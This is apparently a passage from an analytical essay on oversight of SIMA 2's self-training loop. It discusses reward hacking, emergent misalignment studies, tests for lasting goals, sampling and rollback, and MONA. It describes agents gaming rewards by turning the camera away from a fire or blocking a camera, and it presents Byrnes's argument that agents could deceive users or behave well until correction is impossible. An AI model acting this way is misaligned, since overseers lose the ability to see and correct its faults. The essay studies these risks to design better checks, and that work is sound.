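Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models, using coding tasks with known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes but told the model not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most runs. In another version, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes. Both Olmo models then learned to exploit them, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

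The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the version with documents, one Olmo model misbehaved 65% of the time on the "Frame Colleague" test, but its overall misbehaviour score was 12.8%. GPT-OSS-120B changed little on most tests when it learned to hack from the prompt. Training on the documents alone also raised the overall score of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so reward hacking was not the only possible cause.

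A similar effect is possible in SIMA 2, because it is built on a language model and trains on imperfect scores. But the models in these experiments had read descriptions of the loopholes. An agent that learns to turn the camera away from a campfire may never represent this as cheating.

Golechha and colleagues found some indirect support for this distinction. When they penalised models more strongly for moving away from their starting behaviour, the models more often used a loophole without mentioning it in their reasoning. The models also misbehaved less in other ways, and the researchers suspect this was because the models' reasoning more often left out the loophole. If so, a trick that SIMA 2 learns only as a pattern of movement may be less likely to affect its other behaviour. No one appears to have tested this in a game-playing agent.

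Standard tests may miss such effects. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found.

### Tests for lasting goals

The *SIMA 2* report contains no test for lasting or unintended goals. It measures performance in games and how much of Gemini's ability in coding, mathematics and science the agent retains. DeepMind ran those reasoning tests before the agent practised in ASKA, so they don't show whether practice changed anything outside the game.

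A developer could start by calculating Everitt and colleagues' ratio before and after practice. This would show whether the agent makes fuller use of its abilities, but not whether it has goals of its own.

The developer could test for lasting goals by leaving the initial and practised agents in a new game for ten minutes with the instruction "Stand still". If practice has only improved instruction-following, the practised agent should stand still at least as reliably as the initial one. If the practised agent starts gathering sticks or opening the crafting menu, practice may have trained a tendency to do those things into its weights.

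The developer could also change the instruction during an attempt, for example by waiting until the agent is one step from the bush and then telling it to leave the berries. An agent that follows instructions should turn away as readily then as at the start, while one that has acquired a lasting tendency to gather berries may pick them first.

Looking inside the network could help explain such behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model moving through a two-dimensional grid. The researchers could decode a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. A similar method might show whether SIMA 2 still represents the campfire as its destination after a user asks for berries. Decoding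 the campfire's position alone would not be enough evidence, because SIMA 2 may use the campfire as a landmark.

These tests also need to include an agent trained on randomly chosen attempts. More experience of ASKA may make any agent more likely to pick up sticks, because it recognises them more easily. If the agent trained on random attempts also gathers sticks when told to stand still, the cause is probably the extra experience and not the reward.

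## What people still decide when a model sets goals and grades results

People trained the agent before it began practising, wrote the prompts for both Gemini models, chose the game and tested the result. The *SIMA 2* announcement states that practice lets the agent improve, "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention", at tasks it used to fail. That is a fair description of a single attempt in ASKA, because nobody shows the agent how to gather berries and, once the task setter is running, nobody has to write the instruction or watch the video.

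### The human decisions, from the first recording to release

| Stage | What people decide | What the models decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gameplay training | Which games to license, what to record, which recordings to discard | The reasoning and dialogue added to some recordings |
| Worlds for practice | ASKA, and which Genie 3 worlds to train on or hold back | The details of each Genie 3 world |
| Tasks | The fixed list, and the task setter's prompt | Each instruction in the full cycle |
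| Scoring | The rubric's prompt, the preference pairs, the threshold of 50 | The score of each attempt |
| Training | The update rule, and when to stop | The actions in each attempt |
| Final test in ASKA | Each instruction on the way to the shelter | The agent's key presses |
| Release | Who gets access | Nothing |

Demonstrations matter even in a game that has none, such as ASKA, because SIMA 2 used skills there that it had learned from people playing other games. According to the *SIMA 2* report, the developers filtered out poor recordings and adjusted how much each game contributed.

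The task setter's prompt also determines which skills the agent neglects. The report's list of skills for the ASKA prompt omits combat, although the game includes it and it was one of SIMA 2's weaker skills in the training games. If Gemini followed that list closely, the agent would have had little practice at combat.

The preference pairs used to tune the rubric may miss some of the agent's failures. The human judgements that DeepMind collected to calibrate reward models were typically based on recordings of players attempting set tasks. If most of those players were people, the developers tuned the rubric mostly on human failures. But people and the agent tended to fail for different reasons, and the agent may fail in new ways after practice. Developers could collect new pairs from every generation of the agent. If each comparison took two minutes, one rater could compare 200 pairs in less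 than seven hours.

The report gives no rule for when to stop practice. On the fixed list of tasks, practice continued until the agent's average score passed that of experienced players, but the developers don't say whether they chose that stopping point in advance. Stopping when the scores look best partly selects for the reward model's errors.

These decisions are few, but each affects many attempts. In a hypothetical practice run of 200,000 attempts, one sentence in the rubric influences every score. If that sentence leads Gemini to misjudge 3% of the attempts, it adds 6,000 wrong scores to the store.

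Whether DeepMind's statement is accurate therefore depends on what counts as intervention. The cycle doesn't need people to intervene in individual attempts. The setup makes it easy for developers to change the prompts between generations, but the report does not specify whether they did. People also shaped the project from start to finish. It would be more exact to say that DeepMind moved human effort from demonstrating and scoring to writing prompts, choosing worlds and testing.

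### The safety worry, step by step

The worry about this arrangement can be set out as an argument:

1. People review only a small share of the tasks and scores.
2. Errors in the tasks or scores become training data for the next generation.
3. Models from the same family set the tasks, attempt them and judge the attempts, so checks inside the loop can miss errors they share.
4. The skills, and any faults learned with them, carry over to settings where mistakes have real consequences.

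If all four premises are true, the loop could produce a capable agent with a fault that nobody notices until it causes harm. Each premise can be answered, but some answers are better than others.

### Can people read what the loop produces?

The tasks are sentences and the scores are numbers, so anyone at DeepMind can read them. A developer can search the log for "attack" to check whether any task was to attack a villager. Earlier agents often received their goals as images, which are harder to search.

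People could feasibly read every task but not watch every attempt. At five seconds each, one person would need about 280 hours to read 200,000 instructions. Watching the same number of one-minute videos would take more than 3,300 hours, or nearly 17,000 if five raters watched each one.

Problems are also more likely to appear in the videos than in the task instructions. "Clear a path to the workshop" is a harmless instruction, but the agent might carry it out by demolishing a fence, and a score of 85 wouldn't show that. A developer could ask the reward model to explain each score briefly and note when the agent completed the task. This makes scores quicker to check, though a model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong score.

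People can inspect the tasks the agent was given much more easily than what it learned to do. The reply weakens the first premise but does not refute it.

### Do errors have to build up?

People can watch a random sample from each generation and go back to an earlier one when something is wrong. Even a small sample can reveal a fault that training rewards, because the fault becomes more common as training continues.

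Suppose a fault appears in 0.1% of the first generation's attempts, and its share triples with each generation because the reward model scores attempts with the fault higher. Suppose also that people watch 100 random videos from each generation.

| Generation | Attempts with the fault | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 60% |
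| 4 | 2.7% | 94% |
| 5 | 8.1% | Over 99% |

By the end of the fourth generation, the chance that at least one sample has included the fault is about 98%, even though the fault still affects fewer than 3% of attempts. Watching the 400 videos takes under seven hours.

But the viewer also has to recognise the fault. One video in which the agent turns away from a campfire looks like clumsiness, and the viewer might need to see several before suspecting a pattern. A rare fault that training neither rewards nor discourages can stay rare and never appear in the sampled videos.

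To go back to an earlier generation, the developer has to keep a dated copy of the weights, both prompts and the stored attempts. If the developer restores the third generation's weights but leaves the faulty attempts in the store, the fault will return. It will also return, even with an empty store, if a sentence in the rubric caused it. Keeping these copies takes little beyond storage and some discipline.

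This is a strong reply to the second premise, provided that somebody does the sampling. The *SIMA 2* report doesn't describe any such routine.

The third premise has no comparable answer yet. People tuned the rubric, which adds some judgement from outside the Gemini family, but it is still unknown how much the agent's mistakes overlap with the reward model's.

### Do mistakes stay in the game?

The *SIMA 2* report calls simulated worlds a scalable and safe testbed. If the agent destroys a village in ASKA, someone can reload the saved game, which is the best reason not to be alarmed by SIMA 2 as it stands.

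DeepMind intends SIMA 2's skills to be used outside virtual worlds. The announcement describes navigation, tool use and working with others as building blocks for robots and other physical assistants. SIMA 2 found its way around photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, and the report suggests that a similar agent might eventually control a real robot by keyboard and mouse. Since both documents present this transfer as a goal, SIMA 2's confinement to virtual worlds cannot be the long-term argument for its safety.

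Faults may transfer more or less readily than skills. If the rubric rewards taking the shortest route and the villagers in a game don't react to being pushed, an agent could learn to walk straight through them. The habit is harmless in the game but would be dangerous in a robot that shares a corridor with people. No published experiment has tested whether SIMA 2 carries such habits from one setting to another.

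A developer can avoid part of the problem by training the robot's model with the same method instead of reusing the game agent's weights. The robot's model would then start without the game agent's habits. But the developer would have to repeat the practice, and a flaw in the rubric's design could produce the same habit in the new agent.

The argument therefore fails at its last step for SIMA 2 in ASKA. It becomes much stronger if DeepMind puts an agent trained this way among people, which is when missing checks would matter most.

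### Correcting the reward along the way

The report cites *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, when it describes agents that pursue goals by interacting with their environment. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and science, and that AI systems will learn mostly from their own experience over long periods.

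Silver and Sutton want rewards to be *grounded*, meaning that they come from consequences. Their examples include heart rate, exam results and energy use. Somebody who eats a cake has better evidence of its quality than an expert who rates the recipe by reading it, because the expert is guessing. An agent trained on the expert's guesses can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates.

SIMA 2's rubric score is only partly grounded in this sense. Gemini scores each attempt after it happens, so it can reward a method nobody would have predicted. But the score is a judgement about a video rather than a measurement like heart rate.

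Silver and Sutton also propose letting users shape the reward. A neural network would combine several measurements into one reward, and the user's feedback would adjust how it combines them. In ASKA, a user who wanted a comfortable village might start with a reward based on food stocks, shelters and lit fires. If the agent then filled the village with campfires, the user would complain and the network would give fires less weight.

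This would fit SIMA 2's loop, but Gemini or a hand-written program would have to read the food stocks from the screen. The user would also have to stay attentive, which is the work the loop was meant to save.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods. They still expect that people can often correct a bad reward gradually. In the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, they suggest that the system could change its reward at the first signs of human concern, long before it had used up the planet.

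Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that if the user's approval is the highest goal, a sufficiently capable agent can obtain it by deceiving or pressuring the user. Developers usually fix agents by noticing bad behaviour and adjusting the reward. He also thinks this will eventually fail, because an agent that understands the process has a reason to behave well until nobody can correct it. Byrnes expects agents trained on such rewards to be indifferent to people's welfare unless someone finds a better kind of reward.

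They disagree mainly about whether signs of trouble will keep appearing once agents are clever enough to anticipate correction. SIMA 2 is not that clever. It has a short memory and practises brief tasks, and nothing suggests that it models its own training. Silver and Sutton's gradual correction should therefore work on it, as long as people watch for those signs.

But a simpler version of Byrnes's problem can arise much earlier and without any planning. If an agent learns to turn the camera away from a burning campfire, it removes the sign that would have prompted a correction.

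### Control and creativity

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman discussed a related difficulty in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), five years before Clune worked on SIMA 2. An open-ended system is valuable because it keeps producing things its designers did not foresee, but this also means they cannot check those things in advance. Restricting the system makes it more predictable but may also prevent the discoveries that justified building it.

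People decide how open-ended SIMA 2's practice is mostly through the task setter's prompt. A narrow prompt, like the one for ASKA, keeps surprises to a minimum. If the prompt allows anything interesting, the agent might discover a useful skill, such as how to divert a stream, but it might also spend a long time on unhelpful tasks, such as provoking wolves.

One workable compromise is for the developer to let the setter propose anything, but hold back each new kind of task until a person approves it. If 1% of 200,000 proposals were of a new kind, reading those 2,000 instructions at five seconds each would take under three hours. Written rules like AutoRT's could reject the obviously bad ones first. But the agent would have to practise something else while it waited for approval, and a program that groups tasks into kinds will sometimes overlook a new one.

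Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis, Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, gave open-endedness a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. Their definition depends on an observer who sees the system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The products are *novel* if, for any $T > t$, there is a later $T' > T$ with

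$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

An observer who stops watching will thus find the products harder and harder to predict. The products are *learnable* if seeing more of them helps, so that for $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. A television showing static isn't open-ended, because watching more of it doesn't improve the observer's predictions. A fixed list of tasks isn't either, because the observer soon knows everything on it.

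The first ASKA experiment used a fixed list of tasks, so its tasks were not open-ended. With the task setter, practice might be open-ended for a while, but ASKA has a limited number of things to build and menus to open. The *SIMA 2* report suggests that, with endless new worlds, the agent could keep inventing and learning tasks endlessly, but DeepMind has not shown this.

A developer could use the definition for oversight by having a separate language model read the first 10,000 instructions, measuring how well it predicts the next 1,000, and repeating this as the log grows. If prediction errors suddenly rose, the task setter would have begun producing unfamiliar kinds of tasks, and somebody should read the recent ones. The check takes few resources because it needs only the text, but it would miss a change in how the agent carries out familiar instructions.

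The definition also implies that a system can stop being open-ended for people while remaining open-ended for a more capable observer. Once people learn nothing from reading more tasks, their reviews are no longer much of a check. Hughes and colleagues favour building open-ended systems and working on safety alongside them.

Ivaxi Sheth, Jan Wehner, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that open-ended systems are hard to keep aligned, predict and control because they keep changing and build on their own output. In a loop like SIMA 2's, a safety test therefore covers only the generation tested. Running the full set of tests on every generation multiplies the work by the number of generations. A developer could instead run short tests on all of them and the full set on any generation that might leave the laboratory.

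### Which of DeepMind's own safety methods would fit?

Google DeepMind published a safety plan for more advanced systems in April 2025, seven months before it announced SIMA 2. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan, Alexander Matt Turner and colleagues, concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The other risks it identifies are mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems.

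The plan defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. If the system doesn't know that its action will cause harm, the plan classes this as a mistake. An agent that hides the flames because that movement happened to score well is probably closer to making a mistake. The distinction matters less for SIMA 2's developers than for its users, since the developers have to correct the training data in either case.

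The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, which requires good judgements of its behaviour, even when people would struggle to make them unaided. The plan's term for this is *amplified oversight*, and it includes using AI systems to point out flaws in each other's output. The second is to limit the harm a badly trained model can do, through monitoring and restricted access.

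Amplified oversight would suit the reward model. After Gemini scored a video, a second model could generate an objection to the score that cites the relevant moment: "The flames leave the picture at 0:41, and nothing after that shows whether they went out." A person could then check five seconds of video instead of watching a minute. The developer would have to pay for at least one more model call per attempt. If the second model is also a Gemini model, it may miss whatever the reward model misses.

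SIMA 2's access is already restricted while it plays a game on a closed machine. Restricting access would take more work if SIMA 2 used the same keyboard and mouse to control a browser or a robot.

*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a more specific method called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. It is meant to stop an agent from learning multi-step tricks, in which an early action makes a later reward undeserved.

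Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, as in the sum $R_t$ used for the table-top robots. MONA keeps only the immediate reward, $r_t$, and adds an overseer's approval, $A$:

$$R_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t + A(h_t, a_t).$$

The overseer looks ahead and judges whether the action seems like a good idea. The agent gets no credit for what the action leads to later, so a preparatory step earns reward only if the overseer can see its purpose.

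One experiment in *MONA* resembles the hidden campfire. An agent in a small grid world pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to deliver only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a delivery. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to block the camera with a box and then deliver more. An agent trained with MONA gets no reward for blocking the camera, because the overseer doesn't approve of that step and later deliveries don't count towards its reward, so the agent delivers one box as intended.

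In SIMA 2's loop, Gemini would rate short stretches of play as they happened. Turning away from a burning campfire should get a low rating because it does nothing to put the fire out. An undeserved final score would then no longer reinforce turning away.

MONA has considerable drawbacks. With one rating every two seconds, a one-minute attempt would need 30 judgements instead of one. The judgements would also be harder, because knowing whether to go left or right around a hill takes more understanding of the game than recognising a lit shelter in a finished video, and Gemini Pro played DeepMind's games badly without gameplay training. The agent could not learn a useful strategy that Gemini did not recognise as useful. If Gemini gave no credit for climbing a hill to look around, for example, MONA would make the agent's poor exploration worse. MONA also can't prevent a single-action trick if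 that action fools the overseer.

MONA is probably not worth using for the short tasks on the ASKA list, because the agent already gets no credit for effects on later tasks. It would be more useful if attempts became much longer, since the agent would have more opportunity for hidden preparation. A developer could then ask Gemini for approval once per subtask, such as "collect wood before opening the build menu". This would require far fewer judgements, and Gemini is better at judging plans.

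### What DeepMind says it did

DeepMind says it took two precautions with SIMA 2: the team worked with the company's Responsible Development and Innovation Team, and DeepMind released the agent as a limited research preview, giving early access to a small group of academics and game developers. DeepMind said it wanted to collect feedback and learn more about the risks. In both the announcement and the report, it singles out the agent's ability to improve itself as a reason for care.

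A limited preview keeps the number of users small and can bring in outside criticism. However, people who try the finished agent see its behaviour but not the thousands of scored attempts it learned from, so they would struggle to find an error in the rubric. The internal team might have examined those attempts, but DeepMind has not published what the team reviewed, what it found or whether it could have stopped the release.

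### EVE Online

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes DeepMind's next large game project, a partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online. Thousands of players have shared one universe in this space game since 2003, and they run its economy and form its alliances. DeepMind wants to use it to study memory, continual learning, negotiation and plans that last weeks, months or even years.

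The research is to start in an offline copy of EVE Online without live players. It would then move to EVE Frontier, a related game with programmable structures, to study how people and agents coexist in a persistent world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself, or the shooter EVE Vanguard, only once their capabilities are mature.

Moufarek and Bolton discuss SIMA 2 as earlier work and describe a wider programme on systems that learn continuously from experience. They do not mention a model that sets or scores tasks. Their programme is compatible with a loop like SIMA 2's, but also with many other methods, so it should not be read as an extension of the ASKA experiments.

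If DeepMind did use such a loop there, it would make sense to start in the offline copy, where developers could still reload a saved state after a mistake. In a live universe they could restore the agent, but could not easily undo the harm to other players, such as a lost ship or a friendship that ended over it. The announcement doesn't define "mature" or say who would decide when an agent is. If the agent kept learning after it joined live players, approving it once beforehand would not be enough, because it would soon differ from the version people had approved.

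### Robots

Google DeepMind introduced a new robot model on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for turning vision and language into action, with better dexterity, reliability and safety in real-world settings. It is unclear from that description whether a model set any of the robot model's training tasks or rewards.

Google's robotics work includes some parts of such a loop. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) lists uses for the model that include estimating a robot's progress, improving its actions in simulation and repeated self-improvement on real hardware. In one example, Argon builds a simulated copy of a pedal bin so that a four-legged robot can practise opening it to throw away drinks cans. Progress estimates can serve as rewards, as they did when Ghasemipour and colleagues trained robots to push blocks.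 But these examples show what developers can prompt Argon to do, not that Google has combined a task setter and a reward model to train its robots.

SIMA 2's loop could borrow a safety feature from an earlier release. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark that tests whether the robot's reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible, refuse an unsafe action and ask for human help when it is uncertain. The model can also bring the robot to a safe stop if a person comes too close.

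In SIMA 2's loop, the reward model could flag videos with uncertain scores for a person to review. If it flagged 2% of 200,000 one-minute attempts, one rater would need about 67 hours to watch them. The developer would still have to check a random sample of the rest, because the reward model would not flag a video if it confidently scored a hidden fire as extinguished.
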